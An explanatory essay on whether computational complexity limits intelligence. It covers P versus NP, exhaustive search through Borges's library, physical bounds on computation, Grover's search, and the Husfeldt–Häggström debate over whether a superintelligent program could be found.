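# Whether computation limits general intelligence, and what that implies for AI

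## What does it mean to say that computation limits intelligence?

Computational limits on intelligence are bounds on what a person or machine can work out from what it already knows, with the time and memory it has. The idea comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies the time, memory and other resources needed to solve problems. Writers on artificial intelligence have used it to argue that machines can never reach the human level, or can never get far past it, or can only improve themselves slowly.

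A student can learn the axioms of geometry in an afternoon and then struggle with the theorems for a year. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, was answering people who held that a machine can never surprise anyone. He thought they were assuming that once a mind takes in a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". He granted that this assumption is often useful, but it is false, and it hides the limits that computation places on intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted Turing's remark at the start of his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, which argues that philosophers should care about how long a computation takes as well as whether it can be done at all.

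### Algorithms and running time

An algorithm is a procedure, such as long multiplication, specified fully enough for a machine to follow. A problem is computable if some program would solve it given unlimited time and memory. Some problems are not computable. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. But almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, as Aaronson points out, so the more pressing question is which of them are feasible (or tractable), meaning that a solver could actually have the time and memory they require.

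"Problem" here means a whole family of questions of every size. Multiplying 27 by 34 is a single instance of the multiplication problem. The running time of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of the input size n. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Exhaustive search, which means trying every candidate in a set until one passes the test, takes up to 2ⁿ steps when a candidate consists of n yes-or-no choices. (A program that wrote out every possible book would be an extreme case.) The two functions part company quickly:

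| Input size n | n² | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | about 3 × 10²⁸⁴ years |

Faster hardware hardly helps with the third column, where the work grows like 2ⁿ. A machine a million times faster can handle an n only about 20 larger. When the work grows like n², the same machine can handle an n a thousand times larger.

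An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, and in exponential time if it grows like a constant raised to the power n. Theorists treat polynomial time as roughly equivalent to "feasible". Aaronson raises the obvious objection that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far quicker in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, and that some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. He defends the convention mostly on empirical grounds. The algorithms people come up with seldom have such running times, and polynomial time has matched "fast enough to use" often enough for theorists to grow comfortable equating the two. The boundary of polynomial time also stays the same under almost any change in the design of the machine or the way the input is written down, and a polynomial-time program that calls another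 polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time.

### P, NP and a Sudoku grid

A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already filled in. The solver fills the blanks so that every row, column and three-by-three box holds each digit from 1 to 9. Theorists study how running time grows with the size of the puzzle, so they also consider grids of 16 by 16, 25 by 25 and so on, with as many symbols as rows.

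Checking a finished Sudoku grid is easy at any size. A grid with N rows also has N columns and N boxes, each of N cells, so a checker looks at 3N² entries, which is 243 for the 9 by 9 newspaper puzzle and 30,000 for a 100 by 100 grid. Finding the solution is harder. If the newspaper prints 30 digits, it leaves 51 blanks, and there are 9⁵¹ ways to fill those, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸. Nobody solves a Sudoku by trying them all, because the printed digits rule out most entries at once, and each entry the solver settles rules out more. Later sections use "structure" to mean this sort of regularity, which lets a search do better than trying candidates one by one.

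P is the class of problems whose solutions some algorithm can find in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions some algorithm can check in polynomial time. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial".) Formally, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions, such as "does this grid have a valid completion?", and NP only requires a quick check when the answer is yes. A completed grid proves that the answer is yes, but nobody knows of a kind of short proof that always exists when the answer is no. Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that finds the answer quickly also confirms it quickly. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, meaning that whenever solutions can be checked quickly, they can also be found quickly.

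A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-hard and is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A polynomial-time procedure can turn that problem into an enormous Sudoku grid that can be completed exactly when 300 such users exist. A fast method for Sudoku would therefore also give a fast way to find the friends, plan delivery routes, and prove theorems whose proofs are not too long.

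All of this concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest input of a given size. The average case, meaning a typical input drawn from a stated distribution, can be much easier. If P and NP differ, every fast method for Sudoku fails on some grids, but those grids may never appear in a newspaper. Newspaper editors pick puzzles that people can finish, and an ordinary computer solves them almost instantly. A Sudoku player may need only a heuristic, which is a method that often works well but is not guaranteed to do so on every input.

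### Is P versus NP still open?

Whether P equals NP was still an open question as of 5 December 2026, 55 years after it was posed. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists it as unsolved and offers a million dollars for the answer. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof.

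AI did settle two related questions this autumn. The first concerns 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of setting n switches on or off so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition mentions three switches. Since 1999 many researchers had worked on the assumption that 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero, which is called the exponential time hypothesis. In October OpenAI proved the hypothesis false. Its algorithm, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), takes 2 raised to a constant times n · log log n / √(log n) steps, ignoring a polynomial factor. That exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, it is still about 97 per cent of n when there are a million switches. The result surprised theorists, but the algorithm is still very far from running in polynomial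 time.

The second question, VP versus VNP, is an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that the two classes differ. They showed that the permanent, a particular formula in the entries of an n-by-n table of numbers, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications to compute. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that this result does not carry over to P versus NP because a procedure that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than an ordinary program, so a problem that is hard for the procedure may still be easy for the program.

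Most specialists believe that P and NP differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his own confidence at 97 per cent before the exponential time hypothesis fell, 95 per cent after it fell, and 96 per cent after the news about VP and VNP. Several respected conjectures about hardness fell within a month, which raises the question of how much such confidence is worth. In Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel* (2026) and the posts around it, Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for believing that P ≠ NP. The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. The second is that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which he finds hard to believe. He had lamented that no comparable theorem supported the conjectures that have since fallen. Those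 conjectures rested mainly on the record of failed attempts, so that kind of evidence now looks weaker, but his second reason is unaffected.

Specialists disagree more about when a proof will come. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow does not expect one in his lifetime, from people or machines. He explains in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that a proof has to rule out every possible polynomial-time algorithm, including bizarre ones that do no searching and read the answer off some unrelated-looking numerical property of the input. One of his readers objected that Turing also had to rule out infinitely many programs, and did it with a simple proof. Another replied that ruling out programs of every speed is easier, because the prover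 need not reason about what a program can do within a time limit. The reply is fair, but it shows only that Turing's simple proof does not carry over to P versus NP.

Whether P equals NP may matter less to the study of minds than it seems. Even if they are equal, the algorithm that shows it could be too slow for anyone to use, as Fortnow notes in his Computational Complexity post. If they differ, practical solvers and neural networks could still do well on the cases people care about.

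### The argument from computation to minds

We can fail to know something because of an information limit or a computational limit. In an information limit, the data do not determine the answer, as when a Sudoku has only three printed digits and a vast number of valid completions. In a computational limit, the data determine the answer but no feasible procedure can find it, as may happen with a huge Sudoku grid that has exactly one completion, or with a message in a good cipher.

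The argument that computation limits intelligence then runs as follows.

1. Thinking is computation: when a brain or a machine works out an answer, it is carrying out some algorithm.
2. Computation is finite: every physical thinker has a limited number of steps and a limited memory.
3. Many answers that the data fix cost more than any feasible computation.
4. So no mind reaches those answers.

Step 1 has to mean that if a task would take every possible computer 2ⁿ steps, a person cannot do it in n². It is not enough that a computer could eventually imitate a brain. Quantum computers complicate this a little, because they can solve some problems in polynomial time for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method on ordinary machines. It is therefore sensible to count any process that physics allows as "computation".

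Step 2 is the least controversial. Aaronson mentions a rough cosmological limit of 10¹²² bits in any observable process, and 2ⁿ exceeds that number at n = 406.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, and especially on the word "many" in it. Theorists have proved part of this step, namely that some computable problems take more than polynomial time. But none of those problems is known to be in NP, which contains most of the puzzles, plans and proofs. For these, step 3 relies on the unproved belief that P ≠ NP. If the step is about the questions a mind typically meets, rather than the hardest ones, it also needs an assumption about average-case difficulty, which a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish.

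The conclusion is also too strong. Steps 1 to 3 imply only that no mind has a feasible method for getting all such answers reliably and unaided. A mind may still guess an answer or be given one, which it can check quickly if the problem is in NP. Hardness is also a property of families of questions, and for any single grid, a trivial program can print the solution.

### Three claims about AI

People have drawn three different claims from this argument, and later sections refer to them by number:

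1. Computation bounds every mind.
2. The bound leaves little room above humans.
3. The bound puts human-level or self-improving AI out of reach.

Claim 1 is the argument's conclusion, narrowed as just described. It applies equally to brains and computers, so it doesn't help rank them. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's observation that a machine wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly to outdo people; its imperfect heuristics would only have to be better than the ones evolution gave us.

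Claim 2 requires further assumptions about where humans stand. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the reasoning and finds several extra premises: most tasks that matter are hard in the technical sense, the best solver can manage only slightly larger instances than the next best, and slightly larger instances bring only slightly larger rewards. Someone can accept claim 1 and reject all of these premises. The growth table lends the second some plausibility, since a solver that needs 2ⁿ steps can increase n by only 20 when it runs a million times faster. But that figure doesn't apply to a solver that has a better algorithm or accepts a very good answer instead of the best one.

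The half of claim 3 about human-level AI is hard to reconcile with the argument it comes from. If thinking is computation, and brains do it with finite resources, then some feasible computation reaches the human level, because about eight billion brains already perform it. To keep the claim, one has to suppose either that machines cannot match what brains do with anything like the same resources, or that a suitable program exists but finding it would take infeasible computation. Neither possibility follows from claim 1 or claim 2. Aaronson presents both as speculations and credits the second to the mathematician Gil Kalai. He says the first lacks compelling evidence and that a proof would be out of reach even if it were true.

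The half about self-improvement depends on whether the difficulty of designing a better mind grows faster than the designer's ability. The writer Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, supposes that the difficulty grows with at least the square of the intelligence one is aiming for, so that each round of improvement yields less than the last. That is a guess about engineering, and no theorem about Sudoku or 3-SAT bears on it directly. The speed of self-improvement is also independent of claim 2, because machines might improve slowly even if they could eventually far surpass humans, or reach their limit within a week even if it is only slightly above human level.

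## Could a computer find a great book by writing every possible one?

Claim 1, that computation bounds every mind, is easiest to see in a search that would certainly succeed if it ever finished. A book is a string of characters, and there are finitely many strings of any given length. A computer that printed every string up to the length of a long book would print every great novel, every true theory, and instructions for every cure that could fit in that length. The task is computable, and the program is easy to write.

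### The library and its size

In *The Library of Babel* (1941), the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges imagined the universe as a library containing every possible book of a fixed format, with no two the same. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters to a line, so a book holds about 410 × 40 × 80 = 1,312,000 characters. The books use 25 symbols: 22 letters, the comma, the full stop and the space.

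Each of the 1,312,000 positions in a book can hold any of the 25 symbols, so the number of possible books is 25 to the power of 1,312,000. That is about 10¹⁸³⁴⁰⁹⁷, or a 1 followed by about 1.8 million zeros, which is too long to write out in a single book.

The librarians in the story rejoice when they realize that their shelves hold the answer to every problem. Thousands of them rush to find their "Vindications", books that justify a person's life and foretell their future. The narrator has seen two, both about other people, but says a man's chance of finding his own "can be computed as zero".

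Borges (1939), in *The Total Library*, credited Gustav Theodor Fechner with inventing the idea of a library of every possible book and Kurd Lasswitz with first setting it out. In Lasswitz's story *Die Universalbibliothek* (1904), a professor calculates the library's size for a magazine editor who had hoped never to need an author again. With 100 symbols and a million characters to a volume, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ volumes. If each is two centimetres thick, a librarian moving along the row at the speed of light needs two years to pass the first 10¹⁸, a tiny fraction of the total. The editor gives up on the scheme. The story's translator, Erik Born, points out that it ends with the professor saying we should write the volume we need, whereas Borges thought Lasswitz was urging people to build the library.

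Aaronson uses the same example to show why complexity theorists treat some differences of quantity as differences of kind. A person can read a 400-page book in about a week, and the same skill, used repeatedly, would in principle be enough to read every possible 400-page book. But there are so many possible books that reading them all is a different kind of task.

### How many steps physics allows

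A faster computer would get further through the library, so it matters how fast a computer could possibly be. The mathematician Hans Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, proposed a limit that applies to brains as well as machines: nothing can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. (A bit is a single yes-or-no choice, and he counted every bit that passes along a channel inside the system.)

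Bremermann argued that a machine has to represent information physically, for example by the energy level of a component, and that a machine of mass m has at most mc² of energy to use. Under the uncertainty principle, telling two energy levels apart within a time Δt requires a gap between them of at least h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant. Dividing the available energy by this gap gives at most mc²Δt/h distinguishable units, and so at most mc²/h bits per second. For one gram that is about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷, which he rounded up. He called the limit a conjecture because he had assumed that every reading of a signal is a measurement of energy, and he admitted that his argument didn't cover every complication.

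Bremermann calculated that a computer as heavy as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process only about 10⁹³ bits. A grid of 100 by 100 squares, each black or white, has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. He inferred that speed alone would never overcome the difficulties his colleagues were having with pattern recognition and theorem proving. Computers have since become good at both, but not by going through every possible pattern or proof, so his inference has held up.

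In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd extended the calculation by treating everything within the observable universe as one computer. He started from Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin's theorem that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations (such as flipping one bit) per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a kilogram of matter, the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, within a factor of three of Bremermann's figure. Running many processors in parallel does not raise the limit, because dividing the energy among N processors makes each one N times slower.

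Lloyd then took the universe's density ρ to be about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and its age t to be about 10¹⁰ years. The region from which light could have reached us has a volume of roughly c³t³, so it contains about ρc²·c³t³ of energy. Multiplying by the age and dividing by ħ gives ρc⁵t⁴/ħ, or about 10¹²⁰ operations since the big bang. By a similar calculation, the matter in that region could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, enough for some 10⁸³ of Borges's books. Lloyd put the limit at 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can also store information, though he warned that this depends on a quantum theory of gravity that nobody has yet.

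Suppose a computer could write and test a whole string in one operation, which is far too generous. With 25 symbols, there are 25⁸⁵ strings of 85 characters, or about 7 × 10¹¹⁸, and 25⁸⁶ strings of 86 characters, or about 1.7 × 10¹²⁰. So the whole universe, computing since the big bang, could have tried every string of 85 characters but not every string of 86. In one of Borges's books, 85 characters fill one line and five characters of the next line. Trying every string two lines long would take about 10²²⁴ operations, and trying every string a page long would take about 10⁴⁴⁷³.

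These estimates are rough, but the conclusion hardly depends on the details. Lloyd ignored small numerical factors, and physicists have argued about whether the energy limits hold for every conceivable machine. Even if Lloyd's total were too low by a factor of a billion billion, the computer could search texts only 13 characters longer.

### What a quantum computer would add

Lloyd's total already includes quantum computers, since it counts operations of any physical kind. But a quantum computer can search the same number of possibilities with fewer operations. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Lov Grover, 1996) uses the example of a telephone directory that lists N names in random order. An ordinary searcher has to look at N/2 names to have an even chance of finding the right one. Grover's quantum method needs only about √N steps.

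The method works with amplitudes. Each candidate has one, and its square is the probability that the candidate appears when someone reads out the result. At the start every amplitude is 1/√N. The machine then repeats two moves:

1. It flips the sign of the amplitude belonging to the candidate that passes the test.
2. It reflects all the amplitudes about their average, so that an amplitude lying some distance below the average moves to the same distance above it, and the reverse.

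With four candidates, the amplitudes start at ½ each. After the flip they are −½, ½, ½ and ½, and their average is ¼. The reflection takes −½ to 1 and each of the others to 0, so one round finds the right candidate with certainty. When N is large, each early round adds only about 2/√N to the right candidate's amplitude, so the number of rounds has to grow like √N.

Taking the square root reduces the number of steps needed to search all strings of n characters from 25ⁿ to 25ⁿᐟ², so the same number of steps covers strings about twice as long. With the computing capacity of the universe, the search could cover strings of 171 characters instead of 85, still only a little over two lines.

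| Searcher | Operations available | Longest strings it could exhaust |
|---|---|---|
| All computers up to 2001, on Lloyd's estimate | about 10³¹ | 22 characters |
| A computer as heavy as the Earth, running for the age of the Earth | about 10⁹³ | 66 characters |
| The observable universe since the big bang | about 10¹²⁰ | 85 characters |
| The same, using Grover's search | about 10¹²⁰ | 171 characters |

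A better quantum algorithm won't make this search feasible. Grover cites a proof that any quantum computer needs a number of steps at least proportional to √N to search N candidates without information about how they are arranged, and *From Schrödinger's Equation to the Quantum Search Algorithm* reports that his method cannot be improved at all for exhaustive search. This is one of the few parts of the argument about computation and minds that doesn't rely on an unproved belief like P ≠ NP. But the proof covers only searches that ignore structure, and Grover remarks that most interesting problems have some.

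### A short program and a long address

The program that prints the library is about ten lines long. It starts with a book of blanks and works like the mileage counter in a car. It prints the book, changes the last character to the next symbol, and repeats. When a position has gone through all 25 symbols, it returns to blank and the position to its left moves on by one symbol. The program stops when every position is blank again.

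So in one sense the library contains hardly any information. The standard measure here is Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Aaronson notes that the definition ignores how long the program takes to run. The library therefore counts as simple even though no computer could finish printing it.

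A single book is usually far more complex than the whole library, because the shortest program that prints it is usually about as long as the book. Telling 25¹³¹²⁰⁰⁰ books apart takes about 6.1 million bits. Fewer than 2ᵏ programs are shorter than k bits, and each prints at most one book, so fewer than one book in a thousand has a program even 11 bits shorter than those 6.1 million.

The same goes for its address. In *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2015) supposes that the books stand in alphabetical order, in 25 buildings with 25 floors each, and so on. (He was replying to the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt, who had imagined a similar library of programs.) A visitor needs the book's first letter to choose a building and its second letter to choose a floor. By the time they reach the right shelf, they have spelled out all 1,312,000 characters.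 Finding a book this way is the same as writing it, which anyone with a word processor can do.

A good novel has a shorter description than a typical book of gibberish, because ordinary prose is repetitive and a compression program can make it several times shorter. But the compressed version is still as long as a short book, and someone has to supply it, because the ten-line program supplies none of it.

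A catalogue doesn't help either. Lasswitz's professor grants that the library must contain its own catalogue, but a visitor would first have to find it among volumes that list every possible wrong shelf mark. One of Borges's librarians suggests finding book A by first consulting book B, which gives A's position, and finding B by first consulting book C, and so on without end. The complete catalogue would also be as large as the library if shelf marks are as long as books, because each entry would fill a volume.

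### Recognising the good book

Grover assumed that a searcher can test any candidate in a single step. That is reasonable for a telephone directory, but for books it leaves out a large part of the work, which is judging each one. That work would remain even if someone supplied the whole library already printed.

Reading is slow. If eight billion people had each judged one book every second since the big bang, they would have judged about 3 × 10²⁷ books by now. A program could throw out most of the gibberish for them. But if we assume that ordinary prose leaves a writer two sensible choices for each character on average, about 10³⁹⁴⁹⁵¹ readable books would remain.

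Many of the readable books are false. If one book describes a real cure, the library also has 31,488,000 books that differ from it in one character, because each of the 1,312,000 positions has 24 alternatives. Most of these contain an obvious misprint, but one changes "heat the mixture" to "beat the mixture", which reads just as well. About 500 trillion books differ from the original in two characters. Books with more changes describe a different drug and a different dose, with an equally confident account of the patients who recovered. Lasswitz's editor runs into the same difficulty with history. He imagines finding millions of volumes that all claim to tell the true history of the German Empire in the twentieth century and all contradict one another, and he decides he might as well read the historians.

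More computing power would not settle which of those histories is true. The library has every version, so finding one there is no evidence that it is true. This is an information limit, and the reader needs facts from outside the library, such as documents or the memories of people who were there. The same holds for the cure until somebody tries it on patients or knows enough biology to predict its effects.

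A finished Sudoku grid, by contrast, is easy to check, so the only obstacle to finding the answer is the search. The same is true of mathematical proofs written out in full, which a program can check line by line. In these cases, exhaustive search fails because of a computational limit. The library of all books combines the difficulty of searching with the difficulty of checking, so it is a clear argument for claim 1 only where a reliable test exists that takes little computation.

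Grover's method also requires the quantum computer to run the test internally and leave no record of which candidate it examined. Otherwise, the amplitudes won't combine correctly. The test therefore can't rely on a human reader or a clinical trial.

Aaronson writes that if P equaled NP, it would be as if anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. The comparison conveys how surprising that would be, but it is only an analogy. Problems in NP require a test that a computer can run in polynomial time, and nobody has written such a test for greatness. Even with a proof that P = NP and a fast algorithm, a would-be composer would still have to specify exactly what counts as a great symphony.

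Borges's narrator writes down "dhcmrlchtdj" and insists that it has a terrible meaning in some secret language of the library. He is right that the characters alone don't determine what a book says. The word "library" could mean a library in one language and bread in another. So there is no fact about which book is the good one until the searcher has both a language and a test.

### Ashby on selection

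The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control systems, thought the difficulty of selection was the key to intelligence in general. In his 1956 essay *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, he argued that people could build a machine that solves problems too hard for them. Solving a problem, he reasoned, means selecting the right answer from the possible ones, and a machine can do more selecting than its designer did.

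"Nothing is easier than the generation of new ideas", Ashby wrote. A kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube can do it. He imagines a child who doodles the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. It has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50, 73 bits are enough to encode it. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding air molecules are read as bits, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce this code more than a hundred thousand times a second. The child is not a mathematician, because he would have doodled cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as readily. As he learns mathematics, he produces less because he stops writing the false versions. Ashby concluded that we should admire a genius for the ability to throw out bad ideas.

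This is persuasive for short answers, but not for long ones. Each extra bit halves the rate at which the air produces a given message. On Ashby's figures, a cubic centimetre of air would need roughly the age of the universe to produce a particular message of 148 bits, which is about 26 of his symbols. Random activity will never produce a particular good book. Generating every candidate is hopeless, so a generator of long answers is useful only if it does some of the selecting itself, by leaving out nearly all the bad ones.

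Ashby calculated that searching two moves ahead for each side in a simplified version of chess, at a million possibilities a second, would take nearly a billion billion years. But he pointed out that such figures are upper bounds. If there are N possible answers, and each question can rule out half of those that remain, then about log₂N questions are enough. This is also the number of bits needed to write the answer down. Borges's library would require 6.1 million yes-or-no questions, which a computer could get through very quickly if something could answer them.

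He thought the most powerful way to get closer to that lower bound was to select an answer piece by piece. Suppose an answer has a thousand parts, with a hundred possibilities for each. Testing complete answers at one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. If the searcher can test each part separately, the search needs only 100,000 tests and takes little more than a day. For one of Borges's books, this method would need at most 25 × 1,312,000 = 32.8 million tests, or about 380 days at the same rate.

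Whether the search is feasible then depends on whether parts of the book can be tested separately. Ashby argued that economic and social problems often break up into parts that hardly affect one another, though he admitted that nobody had studied the question properly. He also cited the engineer Claude Shannon, who had found that the switching circuits people want in practice are much simpler than the most complex ones possible in theory. A great book can't be tested one character at a time, because only someone who already had the text could say whether the 700th character should be an "e". Testing sentences is more promising, because a reader can often tell that a sentence is bad without seeing the rest of the chapter. But whether a good sentence belongs in the book may depend on what comes three hundred pages later.

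## If blind search is hopeless, how are good books and good minds ever found?

People write good books without looking through all the bad ones, and evolution produced the brains they do it with. Both happened in a finite universe, so some kinds of search must do far better than exhaustive search. It is less clear how far such a search can go. In 2015, two Scandinavian academics disagreed about whether one could ever lead to a program more intelligent than any person.

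### The Library of Turing

The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt (2015) reviewed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of very capable AI, in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The monster in Turing's library"). Husfeldt imagined a library like Borges's in which every volume holds the text of a computer program and every room has a computer to run it on. Most volumes are junk, but one holds a short program that prints "Hello, world!", and another holds Eliza, a 1966 program that imitates conversation by turning the user's sentences into questions.

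Husfeldt was willing to suppose that a mind depends on what a brain does, not on what it is made of. If so, some volume answers every question as Einstein would have, including "Do you like Brahms?" and "Prove the Riemann hypothesis!". He also thought that some volume, the monster of his title, must far surpass every human brain. It would be smug, he wrote, to assume that evolution had already found the best possible problem-solver in a few million generations. But he denied that anyone would necessarily find that volume.

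His main reason was that exhaustive search takes too long. The "Hello, world!" program has 23 characters, and each could be any of 128 symbols. Husfeldt calculated that a computer taking a billion steps a second since the Big Bang could not even have looked at every program of 13 characters. He was right, because the computer would have taken about 4.4 × 10²⁶ steps in those 14 billion years, enough to look at less than a fifth of the 128¹³ (about 2.5 × 10²⁷) such programs. Listing all the programs of 23 characters would take about 10³² years.

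Husfeldt went a little too far when he added that the whole universe lacks the resources to find even very simple programs this way. On Lloyd's estimate of 10¹²⁰ operations, a universe-sized computer could list every program of up to 56 characters. But Eliza is much longer than that. The searcher also has to run each program, which is harder than listing them, and cannot always tell whether one that is still running will ever stop.

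He granted that there are other ways to search. Evolution had produced the human brain by mutation and selection over hundreds of millions of years, so there must be a gradient through the library, a series of small improvements that leads from simple brains to Einstein's. He thought nobody knew how to recognise this gradient or follow it efficiently. Researchers in the 1960s may have believed they were on it with programs that reason with symbols, but researchers had since given up on those programs and turned to machine learning, which he called an unlikely path.

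Husfeldt based this pessimism on the record of his own field, where a generation of serious research had found nothing better than exhaustive search for many simple-looking problems. In a footnote, he cited two hypotheses that make the point precise, P ≠ NP and the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI has since disproved the second, but with an algorithm too slow to make searching a library practical. Husfeldt also admitted that he was betting the future of civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he could not define.

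### Häggström's reply

Häggström agreed with much of this, including that P probably differs from NP, but he did not see why it should stop anyone from finding a superintelligent program. People do many wonderful things without solving NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Exhaustive search is the best method only if the library has no structure. He thought it plainly had some, since otherwise programmers could not write useful programs.

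He compared it with the Library of Mendel, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. This library holds every DNA sequence up to some great length, such as ten billion letters. DNA has only four letters, but the sequences are so long that they far outnumber the books in Borges's library. Dennett called the sequences that code for viable organisms "Vast but Vanishing", because there are far more of them than particles in the observable universe, but they make up an extremely small fraction of the library.

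Life cannot have found working genes by exhaustive search. Even on the generous assumption that 10⁴⁰ cells have lived on Earth and each tried a different DNA sequence, they could have covered every sequence of only 66 letters, and a typical human gene has thousands. Häggström expected the Library of Turing to be at least as easy to navigate, because people could imitate evolution there and also use their intelligence to make larger jumps than mutation allows. He thought there was a good chance of superintelligence before the end of the century, perhaps much sooner.

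Häggström and Husfeldt also disagreed about copying a brain that already exists. Bostrom had written that once scientists can simulate small pieces of brain tissue automatically, the rest is a matter of scaling, and Husfeldt had answered that scaling is the whole problem. Häggström replied that the work should grow roughly in proportion to the size of the brain, because copying doesn't require a search through combinations. In the comments on Häggström's post, Husfeldt said he had never claimed the growth was exponential. He guessed that it might be quadratic, in which case simulating Einstein would take 100 billion ordinary computers. A reader pointed out that each neuron has only about a thousand connections, and Husfeldt conceded that he had no particular reason to choose the quadratic figure. Ten million of the same computers would be enough if the human brain has 10¹⁴ connections, as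 another comment says, and if Husfeldt's guess of 100 updates a second is right. However, as he said, nobody knows how to describe a neuron in so few operations.

### How much feedback a search needs

Häggström's argument depends on structure, and the search for a Borges book shows how much difference it makes. Ashby's method, which finds the book letter by letter, needs at most about 33 million guesses, provided a judge says after each guess whether the letter is right.

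A less helpful judge might approve only when a whole block of k letters is right. Each block has 25ᵏ possibilities and there are 1,312,000/k blocks, so the search takes at most 25ᵏ × 1,312,000/k guesses.

| Letters that must be right before the judge approves | Most guesses needed | Time at a billion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 | 2.6 × 10¹² | 43 minutes |
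| 10 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 400 years |
| 20 | 6 × 10³² | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 80 (one line) | 1.1 × 10¹¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁹⁹ years |

The library is the same size in every row. A search that would take a fraction of a second becomes impossible because the judge stops giving credit for small improvements.

A single score for the whole book, such as the number of correct letters, works just as well as having the judge point to the wrong letter. The searcher changes one letter, keeps the change if the score rises, and undoes it otherwise.

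The biologist Richard Dawkins called this kind of process cumulative selection. In his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, he described a program that started from 28 random characters and gradually changed them into a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁴⁰ strings of that length. The program copied its current string many times with occasional errors, kept the copy that most resembled the line, and repeated. In the first run he reported, it reached the line in 43 generations.

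Dawkins warned that the example is misleading in one way. His program compared every string with a known answer, whereas evolution has no target. An animal that sees slightly better than its rivals tends to leave more offspring, whatever eyes may turn into a million years later. So a search can use a helpful test even though nobody knows what it will find. But it can also get stuck. If every small change makes an animal worse, selection will keep it as it is, even when a completely different design would be far better.

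### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

A well-known mathematical result seems to rule out any such shortcut. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (David Wolpert and William Macready, 1997) proves that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of scoring the candidates. More exactly, let P(d | f, m, a) be the probability that method a has seen the list of scores d after trying m different candidates, when the rule f assigns the scores. The sum of this probability over every possible rule f is the same for every method a.

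An example with three books shows why. If each is either good or bad, there are eight ways to label them. Suppose a searcher opens book A and finds that it is good. B and C are each good in two of the four remaining labellings, so the searcher has learned nothing about either. Two tries find at least one good book in six of the eight labellings, whatever order the searcher chooses, even if the second choice depends on the first result.

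The theorem therefore assumes that every labelling counts equally. In nearly all labellings of Borges's library, a good novel with one misprint is no more likely to be labelled good than a page of random letters. Nearly all labellings are also so irregular that the shortest description of one is about as long as a list of its verdicts on every book.

Actual readers don't judge books like that, and natural selection doesn't work that way either. A human baby carries several dozen new mutations and almost always survives, so sequences close to a viable one are usually viable too. In his book *No Free Lunch*, William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, argued that Darwinian evolution is impossible. Häggström accused him of using mathematics to hide the assumption that this structure doesn't exist, a mistake Husfeldt did not make.

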